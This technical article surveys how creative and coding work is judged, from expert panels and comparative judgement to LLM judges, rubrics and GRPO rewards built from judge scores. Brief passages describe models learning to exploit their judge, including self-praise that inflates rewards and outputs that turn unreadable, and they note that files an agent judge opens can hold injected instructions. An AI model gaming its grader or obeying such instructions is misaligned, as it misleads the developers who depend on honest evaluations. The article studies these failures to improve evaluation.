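Psychologists who study creativity often use a panel of experts instead of a formula. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, people make something, such as a poem or a collage, and experts in that field independently rate the results for creativity. The experts compare the pieces with one another rather than against a list of criteria, and the researchers average their ratings. One set of instructions to judges included the line, "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery". The technique can therefore produce a stable ranking without identifying the criteria behind it.

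In *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, 2004), 13 experts rated stories, personal narratives and poems by American eighth-graders. Coefficient alpha, which estimates how consistent a panel's average rating is on a scale up to 1, was 0.94 for the stories, 0.96 for the narratives and 0.87 for the poems. A large panel can reach such values even if its members agree only moderately. By the standard formula, the alphas for stories and poems imply average correlations between two judges of about 0.55 and 0.34. The researchers also checked three random pairs of judges for each type of writing. Those pairs' correlations averaged 0.76 for stories and 0.66 for poems, so they probably agreed more than most pairs did. The pupils also varied widely in ability, which makes agreement easier.

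Some panels of judges fail to agree. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five experts rated haiku with so little agreement (reliability below 0.20) that the researchers dropped their ratings.

In comparative judgement, a judge sees two pieces and picks the better one, so judges do not have to agree on what "7 out of 10" means. A statistical model then turns many judges' choices into a scale. In one common model, the probability that piece A beats piece B is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), where a and b are their positions on the scale. Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company No More Marking runs such assessments for schools, report that two people choose the same piece of children's creative writing about 85% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so this is equivalent to a kappa of 0.70.

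Readers agree less about accomplished writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed readers pairs of excerpts in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. The kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among 28 expert readers from postgraduate writing programmes and 0.08 among 516 college-educated general readers. The two groups also had opposite preferences when the models worked from a prompt alone. Based on the fitted odds ratios, the experts chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%.

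### One quality or several tastes?

Readers may disagree about a story because their ratings measure the same quality with some error. Reader j's rating of story i is then qᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where qᵢ is the story's quality and eᵢⱼ is an error due to a hasty reading or a bad mood. Averaging is the right response because independent errors tend to cancel out. If a single rating is typically off by one point, the mean of 16 is off by about a quarter of a point. Under this model, the 85% agreement on children's writing is what we would expect if each judge picked the better piece 92% of the time.

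Readers may also want different things. The rating then includes a third term for how well the story suits the reader's taste, and averaging more readers does not remove it. Suppose an agent writes three drafts for an audience split equally between two tastes:

| Draft | Readers who like spare prose | Readers who like ornate prose | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Ornate | 3 | 9 | 6 |
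| In between | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

An optimizer that maximizes the mean rating keeps the third draft, even though no reader likes it best. If it had kept the two groups' ratings separate, it could have given every reader a draft they rated 9.

The best evidence for distinct tastes is a comparison of poets with students. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had 10 published poets and 106 students rate the same 205 short science-fiction poems. Individual students agreed with each other much less than the poets did (alpha was 0.58 against 0.80 for panels of equal size), but the average of all the students was very stable, with an alpha of 0.94. That average correlated only 0.22 with the poets' ratings, or 0.24 after correcting for the remaining noise. The correlation should have been high if the students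 had been judging the same quality as the poets, only less consistently.

The poets may recognize a quality that the students miss, which would make this a difference in skill. This view underlies the consensual assessment technique, in which experts are the final authority. But the experts' agreement alone doesn't prove it, because similar training may have given them similar preferences. Whose judgement to use also depends on the purpose. A literary magazine has reason to follow the experts, while a developer whose agent writes for the general public has reason to care what the public enjoys.

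Pooling the readers would hide that choice. If each of the 544 readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment had one vote, the AI excerpts would win with about 56% of the votes, and the result wouldn't show that the experts strongly preferred the human ones. The groups' tastes do overlap, though. After the researchers trained a model on individual authors' complete works, both groups preferred its excerpts, the experts 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

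Within each group, it is harder to say how much of the disagreement is noise. One test is to have the same people judge the same pieces again some weeks later, since readers with settled tastes should repeat their verdicts more often than careless readers. Chhun and colleagues' data can't be used for this test because no annotator rated the same story twice. The noise can be considerable even where standards are comparatively explicit, as when METR's maintainers rejected code that their own projects had once merged.

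## How does an LLM judge assess a piece of work?

An optimizer may need thousands of assessments, far more than a panel of readers can supply, so developers often ask a language model instead. The judge's prompt contains the task, the work and usually some criteria. It may also contain a reference answer, a few sample assessments, or the record of steps by which an agent produced the work. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

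ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the work, C is everything else in the prompt, and ŷ is the verdict. In this basic form, the judge has nothing to go on except x, C and what it learned in training.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt. The judge receives a conversation and one criterion, and must give an explanation and a true-or-false answer on whether the last reply meets the criterion. Under the prompt's rules, a reply must satisfy every part of the criterion, but examples that follow "such as" are optional.

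Developers also choose what to withhold from the judge. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge an agent's final code change but not the record of its steps, because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning can sway the verdict. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) hid the weight of each criterion so that it could not influence the judge's answers.

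### A single score

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a number, such as a mark from 0 to 10 for a story. This takes one model call per story, but the judge has to decide what a 7 means without seeing any other stories. Scores also tie. If eight drafts get 7, 8, 8, 8, 7, 8, 8 and 7, five share first place.

A finer scale breaks some ties but does not reliably make the judge more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had two judges assess answers to medical and scientific questions, once with true-or-false verdicts and once with marks from 0 to 10. They measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. The marks were more repeatable than the verdicts in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge's marks were also more accurate than its verdicts in three of four settings, but the larger judge's marks were less accurate in all four.

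### Pairwise comparison

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two pieces of work and picks the better one. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) applies this to the files that agents produce. The judge receives slides as page images, web pages as screenshots and videos as sampled frames. It compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, because LLM judges can favour a piece for its position in the pair.

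The usual way to turn many such choices into a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, the formula already given for comparative judgement of children's writing:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

Here θᵢ is the strength of candidate i. A program finds the strengths that make the judge's actual choices most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Developers therefore fix one candidate's rating, often at 1000, and many use the Elo scale from chess. On that scale, a candidate that wins a share p of its comparisons with an opponent is ahead by

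R₁ − R₂ = 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model to write better fiction and had GPT-5.2 compare its stories with those of the untrained model. The trained model won 73.9% of the comparisons, which gave it a rating of 1000 + 400 log₁₀(0.739 / 0.261) ≈ 1181, against 1000 for the untrained model. A model trained by a rival method won 57.5%, which gave it a rating of 1052.

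These ratings imply that the first trained model should beat the second 68% of the time, and it won 71.4%. The predictions are much worse for a stronger opponent. The untrained model won only 1.8% of its comparisons with a larger model from the same family, so Bradley-Terry predicts that the trained model would win about 5%. It won 27.9%. Noise may explain part of the difference, because each evaluation used only 40 pairs of stories. GPT-5.2 judged each pair seven times, but repeated judgements don't increase the number of stories. Bradley-Terry also assumes that a writer is equally strong against every opponent, so a rating is better for summarizing past comparisons than for predicting new ones.

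*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that comparisons should be more stable than scores when developers change the judge's model or prompt, provided the judge's preferences are reasonably consistent. A harsher judge may give every story a lower score but still prefer the same one. But a comparison cannot show whether the better of two stories is good.

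The main practical drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of comparisons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n candidates, so 100 versions of an agent need 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring them would need 100 calls. Developers can reduce the number by comparing only some of the pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which Bradley-Terry and a simple count of wins performed almost identically when every pair was available, but Bradley-Terry did slightly better when some were missing. Bradley-Terry accounts for the strength of each candidate's opponents, so a candidate doesn't gain an advantage from meeting only weak ones.

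A model that is good at comparing two pieces of work may not be equally good at scoring them separately. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked judges by how well they could tell good conversations from flawed ones, first by comparing them in pairs and then by scoring each one separately. The two rankings correlated at 0.81, so they broadly agreed but placed some judges differently.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question with a list of narrow ones. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and code combines the answers:

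r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so meeting it lowers the score. Suppose an issue reports that a program crashes when a user exports an empty file, and two pull requests try to fix it:

| Criterion | Weight | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting an empty file no longer causes a crash | 5 | Met | Not met |
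| The change includes a test for empty files | 3 | Not met | Met |
| The documentation describes the new behaviour | 2 | Met | Met |
| The change edits unrelated files | −2 | Met | Not met |

Request A scores (5 + 2 − 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.5. Request B scores (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. A maintainer could merge A once its author added a test and removed the unrelated edits, whereas B is tidy but does not fix the crash. The separate answers clearly show that A is better, but an optimizer that receives only the two scores cannot distinguish the requests. FrontierCode's rule on blocking criteria would also separate them if fixing the crash counts as a blocking criterion.

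Asking about all the criteria in one call is cheaper than using a separate call for each, but Zhang and colleagues found that it made judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first half of the list.

Rubrics can distinguish between pieces of work that a test suite treats as equal. Gerek and colleagues used a rubric to score 7,291 code changes that 15 systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. The judge read each change but did not run it. Given a passing and a failing change for the same problem, the judge scored the passing one higher about 83% of the time. Among the failures, changes that passed none of the tests for the requested fix had an average rubric score of 0.47, and those that passed some averaged 0.72.

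The scores were a poor substitute for running the code, though. About 18% of the failing changes scored at least as high as the average passing one. A score of 0.8 means that a change meets an estimated 80% of the weighted requirements in its rubric, not that it has an 80% chance of passing the tests.

### Who writes the rubric?

Experts, a model or both can write a rubric. Expert-written criteria like FrontierCode's take days of work per task, whereas Gerek and colleagues paid about $0.25 for a model to write a typical rubric and half a cent for each judgement. They describe an earlier project in which a model drafted the criteria from a known fix and developers revised them before use.

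A model that writes a rubric after reading only the issue tends to produce vague criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues compared such rubrics with ones written by an agent that first explored the project's code. The model without the code wrote a criterion about whether the change modified "the kbd role implementation file", while the agent referred to the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`. The researchers then had a coding model attempt each SWE-bench Verified problem 16 times and compared ways of choosing one attempt. Choosing at random solved 22.6% of the problems, a judge without a rubric 37.1%, and the rubric based on the code 40.6%. The rubric written without the code did 4 points worse than the one based on it, and slightly worse than the judge without a rubric. With a second coding model, the gap between the two rubrics was only 1.4 points, and the one written without the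 code would still have beaten that judge.

However, specific criteria can exclude good solutions. A correct fix in another class would fail the criterion about `KeyboardTransform`, much as a correct function fails a test written for a different function name. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine cases where a change passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classified 54% of the rubric-based objections as useful, such as a missed edge case, and the rest as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise misguided. Gerek and colleagues told their agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could satisfy. Even so, the human-written fixes merged by the projects averaged 0.81, and 9% of them scored below 0.5. Some of those fixes may have real shortcomings, and the judge may have made mistakes, so we can't tell from these figures how many criteria were unnecessary.

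The choice of criteria also affects the score more than the judge's inconsistency does. When Gerek and colleagues repeated the judgements with the same rubric, a change's score had a standard deviation of 0.02. When they had the agent write the rubric again, the standard deviation was 0.08. An optimizer should therefore use the same rubric to score all the versions it compares on a task.

A badly written rubric can make an LLM judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, where guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of the pairs without a rubric, but in only 42.9% with a rubric that it had written from the question alone.

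One remedy for vague criteria is to split them repeatedly. A model reads the task and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that nearly every answer meets does little to help rank them. For a set of stories, "the setting is vivid" might become "the setting affects what a character decides" and "the description uses a sense other than sight". The procedure drops criteria that overlap with existing ones or that favour an answer from a weak model over one from a strong model. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On average, the rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

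The weights then correct for criteria that measure nearly the same thing. If Σ is the matrix of correlations between criteria, the weights are w = Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a column of ones. For example, if two criteria correlate at 0.8 with each other and neither correlates with a third, the first two each get a weight of 1/√1.8 ≈ 0.75 and the third gets a weight of 1.

With these rubrics, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3%. It was already 70.0% with equal weights, so the splitting and filtering account for most of the gain. On a separate set of human preferences, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 73.7%. The filter assumes that the stronger model's answer is better, so it could discard a sound criterion, such as plain wording, on which the weaker model happens to do well.

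### Written criticism

A judge can also describe a fault without giving a score. For a detective story it might write, "The letter in the second paragraph names the thief, so the search that follows has no suspense." The writer then knows what to change, even if suspense was not among the criteria. Zhang and colleagues tested one round of such advice on medical and scientific questions. The judge chose up to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight and wrote specific advice, and the model then revised its answer. Scores from a separate grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

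When a judge gives both criticism and a verdict, their order matters. A language model writes from left to right, so criticism that comes first can influence the verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared both orders with a verdict alone. Giving the verdict first and then explaining it was the most accurate method in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, the criticism also supported the verdict more often in this order than when it came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then stick to it.

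### Judges that gather evidence

Sometimes a judge needs evidence that is not in its prompt. An agent may claim in its final message that it saved a chart, but the judge can confirm this only by looking in the folder. A judge that is itself an agent can check by opening files, running code or searching the web. After reading each result, it either makes another check or gives its verdict.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach along with DevAI, the benchmark Zhao and colleagues later used to test their evolutionary search. DevAI has 55 AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, some of which depend on others. In one task, the agent must follow a blog post to write a script that hides text in images, save the images at 1080p, and create examples that contain the word "FUTURE".

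Three coding agents running on GPT-4o attempted the tasks. Three experts then spent 58 hours deciding which requirements the agents had met. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, so the three spent another 28.5 hours debating until they reached a consensus. The researchers measured how often each judge's verdict matched that consensus. Neither judge in the table below had the agents' records of their steps. The last column gives the agreement a judge would reach by always answering "not met", calculated from the share of requirements that the experts considered met.

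| Coding agent | Plain judge | Agent-as-a-Judge | Average single expert | Always "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% | 55.2% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% | 57.1% |

The plain judge scored 60.4% for OpenHands, barely better than answering "not met" every time. The judge that gathered evidence did about as well as a single expert, but a majority vote of the three experts did better, at 94% to 95%. The experts had an advantage, since the consensus was their own.

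Most of the improvement came from finding and reading the right files. On OpenHands' work, a version of the judge that could only ask the model for a verdict agreed with the consensus 65.0% of the time. Adding a map of the project's files raised agreement to 76.0%, then the ability to read those files raised it to 82.2%, and a tool for locating the relevant ones raised it to 90.4%. The design omits a memory of earlier verdicts because, with it, one mistake led to others. Giving the judge the agent's record of steps helped with MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot but not with OpenHands.

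The evidence-gathering judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours for the whole evaluation. The plain judge cost $29.63 and took 11 minutes. The experts took 86.5 hours, which would have cost $1,297.50 at the assumed wage of $15 an hour, a low rate for experts.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. Judges decided whether an agent had succeeded. Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks, where a judge can learn little about the finished slide from a list of clicks, but only 2 points on one set of database tasks. A stronger model can partly make up for missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them.

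The November 2026 survey by You and colleagues found no consistent advantage for agentic judges on three benchmarks where the task is mostly to pick the better of two answers. On JudgeBench, the best of five agentic judges scored 66.7%, while an ordinary judge trained to reason scored 67.7%. The other four agentic judges scored between 44.8% and 51.9%. The judges ran on different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools. These benchmarks also supply complete answers as text, which gives a judge little to inspect compared with a folder of code or a slide deck.

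Judges that gather evidence can misread a tool's output or retrieve weak evidence and still produce a verdict that looks well supported (You et al.). A file or web page that the judge opens may also contain instructions meant to manipulate the judge, so developers need to restrict what its tools can do.

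## How are judgements used as rewards to train a model?

Reinforcement learning uses a judge's scores to change a model's weights, so that the model's later attempts are better even without a judge. Most experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same task.

### GRPO step by step

Suppose the task is to write a short story from a brief. The model writes four stories, choosing its words with some randomness so that they differ, and the judge scores them 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, give the formula that turns each reward Rᵢ into an advantage Aᵢ:

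Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are 0, 0, 0.3 and −0.3. The standard deviation is √((0 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.09)/4) ≈ 0.212. Dividing the differences by it gives advantages of about 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41.

The training program then adjusts the weights to make every token of the third story more likely and every token of the fourth less likely. The first two stories have no direct effect. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the program tries to increase the average over all tokens of

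min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from a token in the third story once it has become 20% more likely, so a single batch of scores cannot change the model too much. A further term penalizes the model for moving far from its starting version. The updated model then writes new stories for other briefs, and the cycle repeats.

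An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward for each task. GRPO instead uses the mean reward from a group of attempts at the same task, which takes less compute. For an agent, an attempt is a whole sequence of steps, and the reward often comes only at the end.

### Which judging errors affect training?

Suppose the stories' true qualities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and a lenient judge adds 0.2 to each. The scores become 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.4, but the advantages stay the same because subtracting the mean removes the extra 0.2. This kind of leniency is harmless unless it would push scores past the top of the scale. If the judge adds 0.5 and the scale ends at 1, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.7, and the best story ties with two weaker ones.

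Leniency towards a particular style does cause harm. Suppose the second story ends with a paragraph praising the story, and the judge gives it an extra 0.3. The scores are now 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the advantages are about −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 and −1.51. The model learns to praise its own stories as strongly as it learns whatever made the third story good. Training also makes the first story less likely, although neither the story nor its score has changed.

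If a judge gives all four stories 0.5, the model learns nothing from its scores, because every difference from the mean is zero. Yet its scores are off by only 0.15 on average, which makes it more accurate by this measure than the judge that added 0.2, whose scores are off by 0.2.

Such ties are common. In the training part of their comparison of judging methods, Zhang and colleagues had a model write eight answers to each question. When each criterion got a separate true-or-false verdict, 26% to 38% of the pairs of answers to the same question had the same reward, depending on the models and the subject. For 3% to 8% of the questions, all eight answers had the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from them. That share rose as high as 34% when a small judge assessed all the criteria in one call.

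Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 yield the same advantages as the original four, and a trivial difference within a group gets as much weight as a large one. The scores from Gerek and colleagues' judge varied by about 0.02 when it repeated an assessment with the same rubric. That much noise hardly matters when scores range from 0.2 to 0.8, but it can determine which attempts the model learns from when they are almost equally good.

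### Rubric scores as rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones. Each question had its own rubric, which GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote from a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric has separate criteria for applying the formula, recommending the smaller dose and explaining why. An answer that stops at 780 therefore earns some credit for the calculation, and the judge can rank it above an answer with no relevant content. Checking only the final dose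 would give both answers zero.

The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the judge assessed each criterion separately and code computed the weighted share of the criteria that the answer met. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall. Compared with training on marks from a judge that had no rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

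GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from the model adapting to this judge's preferences. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because that benchmark has an answer key.

A further experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

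| What the judge used to give its mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge better information about the question, in either form. Human-written rubrics did no better than model-written ones based on a reference answer.

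A fixed list of general criteria for every question, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Weighting the criteria by importance seemed to matter little. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. When Gunjal and colleagues repeated the training with judges of different sizes, the trained models scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them. Rubrics raised scores the most for models trained with the smallest judges.

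### Pairwise rewards for creative writing

A reward for creative writing has to cover more than the explicit requirements of the brief. *RLMR* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based only on whether its work met such requirements. The model's score for following instructions rose from 74.78% to 83.94%, but its score for writing quality fell from 6.14 to 5.73.

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba used pairwise judgements to reward quality. Their judge reads two drafts, writes principles suited to the brief, criticizes both drafts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Comparing every pair of drafts in a group would take many calls to the judge, so the training program picks one draft at random as a temporary reference. A draft that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other draft gets −1.

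A very good or very bad reference would give nearly every draft the same advantage, so the program skips a brief if the advantages add up to more than 60% of the group's size in either direction. With 16 drafts, it keeps a brief with 12 wins and 4 losses (a sum of 8, or 50%) but skips one with 13 wins and 3 losses (a sum of 10, or 62.5%). The references come from the model's own latest work, so they improve as the model does.

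The researchers compared this method with ordinary GRPO, using a judge that gives each draft a single score. The table below gives the results on 211 requests, mostly in Chinese. A separate scoring model, trained on preferences that drew on human annotations, assessed the outputs.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Single-score rewards | Pairwise rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 1.23 | 2.83 | 3.84 |
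| A model already trained on example answers | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.93 |

On the public benchmark WritingBench, both starting models scored higher when trained with single-score rewards. Jia and colleagues discount this result for the base model (8.87 against 8.29) because many of its responses had become unreadable as it learned to exploit its judge.

The best evidence is a comparison by human assessors on 166 requests, which used the second starting model. The assessors preferred the model trained with pairwise rewards to its starting version 47 times, preferred the starting version 13 times and found the rest about equal, which is a clear improvement. Against the model trained with single-score rewards, the pairwise model won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 46 decided cases would occur nearly one time in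 five. The human assessments therefore support training on a judge's rewards much more strongly than they support pairwise rewards over single scores. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not be responsible for the whole difference.

*UniCreative* (2026), a later project that also trains on pairwise judgements, argues that preferences are closer to human intuition and vary less with the difficulty of the prompt, and that comparison makes it harder for a model to earn rewards by writing longer responses. The argument about difficulty is weaker when the alternative is GRPO, which already compares attempts at the same prompt by subtracting their mean reward.

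### Judges as rewards for coding agents

Coding agents usually learn from test results, but running tests during training requires a working copy of each project with the right software installed. Tests also produce many tied scores, and GRPO provides no training signal when all the attempts at a hard problem fail or all the attempts at an easy one pass.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that reads the full record of an agent's attempt and predicts whether it solved the problem, answering "yes" or "no". The judge's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers. The reward combines this score, s, with the outcome of the attempt. A solved problem receives 1 + s, an unfinished attempt receives −0.5 + s, and any other attempt receives s. Since s lies between 0 and 1, no failed attempt can receive more than a successful one, but two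 successful attempts can receive different rewards.

The researchers used these rewards to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained agent solved 54.8% of problems with the combined reward and 51.8% with tests alone. With the judge alone, the agent improved faster at first but did less well in the later stages. On four other benchmarks, the judge alone did about as well as the tests:

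| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A less reliable judge only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

*Dockerless* (2026) reports that a judge can replace test execution throughout training. Its 9-billion-parameter agent trained without a software environment for each project and solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, 50.0% of SWE-bench Multilingual and 35.2% of SWE-bench Pro. An agent trained with real tests solved 35.7% of SWE-bench Pro, so the judge's rewards were nearly as useful on that benchmark.

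A judge can also choose the examples from which a model learns. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose several actions at each step. A judge picked one, using a rubric that favours actions that follow a sensible workflow, produce useful information, use earlier findings and avoid errors. The researchers kept only the attempts that passed the tests, then trained the agent to imitate 500 of them. This is simpler than GRPO because the model only imitates good examples and does not learn from bad ones.

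The agent, a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. Training it to imitate attempts selected by tests alone raised the figure to 36.6%, and adding the judge raised it to 42.6%. The agent also needed fewer steps, 32.0 on average compared with 35.2. This judge could reject wasted steps as they happened, whereas tests cannot detect them in a successful attempt.

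When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that already solved 48.0% of the problems, its score rose to 50.6% with the judge and fell to 46.8% with tests alone. The judge could solve only 43% of the problems. A judge may therefore improve an agent stronger than itself, although differences of two or three points on 500 problems could be due to chance. The judge also had access to the correct fix written by a human, which made its task much easier than the agent's.

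Judges can also help without any training. In Raghavendra and colleagues' second experiment on choosing one of 16 attempts, a judge with a rubric based on the project's code picked a correct attempt for 54.2% of the problems, compared with 49.0% for tests written by a model and 39.6% for random choice. Perfect selection would have reached 65.6%.

Tests provided the final scores in all these coding experiments. The judge in *SWE-RM* had also learned from test-labelled attempts, so it wasn't trained to recognize the faults in style and design that led maintainers to reject passing code. These results support using judges in place of tests to save resources or get more detailed feedback, but they don't show that training on a judge's rewards produces code that maintainers are more likely to merge.

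### Spreading one verdict over an answer

In GRPO, every token of an answer has the same advantage. If a long medical answer gets a high reward for one useful sentence, the model also becomes more likely to produce the padding around it. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's internal calculations to estimate which tokens led to the reward.

Inside a language model, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each token. After the judge decides that an answer meets a criterion, the program calculates how the log-probability of that verdict would respond to a small change in each token's embedding. This set of sensitivities is the gradient, gₜ for token t. Multiplying it by the embedding eₜ gives the token's estimated contribution, bₜ = gₜ·eₜ. The program turns the contributions into positive shares that add up to 1, then divides the reward r accordingly:

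αₜ = exp(bₜ/τ) / Σ exp(bₖ/τ), and rₜ = αₜ·r.

The constant τ controls how strongly the reward concentrates on a few tokens. The product gₜ·eₜ estimates how much the log-probability of the verdict would fall if zeros replaced the token's embedding. The estimate assumes that the log-probability changes in proportion to the change in the embedding, which is only roughly true for a change that large.

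As a simplified example, suppose an answer gets a reward of 0.6 and its three sentences have shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Multiplying the reward by each share gives the sentences their own rewards of 0.12, 0.42 and 0.06. The program credits each sentence with its own reward plus the rewards of all later sentences, because earlier text affects what follows. The totals are 0.60, 0.48 and 0.06. The program compares these totals with those of the other answers in the group and calculates a separate advantage for each token. The last sentence gets little credit, as it should if it is padding. But padding at the start would get full credit, so the method only partly solves the problem.

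The method also cannot locate an omission. If an answer omits an important side effect, the judge marks that criterion as not met, and there is no reward to distribute. The method can locate a fault that appears in the answer if the rubric has a negatively weighted criterion for it.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained three small models on medical and scientific questions. The judge in each case was an unchanging copy of the model before training. Two larger models, neither of them used as a judge in these runs, graded the results. On HealthBench, the scores were:

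| Model | Grader | Untrained | GRPO | Grad2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-30B | 32.2 | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mistral Small | 28.1 | 32.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B | 45.5 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral Small | 39.3 | 39.6 | 42.0 |

Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four test sets and two graders. On two medical test sets, it reached GRPO's level in just over half as many training steps. Because Grad2Reward won under both graders, it is less likely that the models had merely learned to produce what one grader scores highly, but no people assessed the answers.

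Replacing the copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with a stronger training judge, Qwen3-30B, raised the HealthBench score surprisingly little, from 44.5 to 45.9. The method needs access to the judge's weights, so developers cannot use it with a judge available only through a company's online service.

### Does the most accurate judge train the best model?

A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of examples can still fail when used for training. Early in their project, Shum and colleagues built two judges that seemed equally good at choosing the best of several coding attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with the first judge but collapsed with the second.

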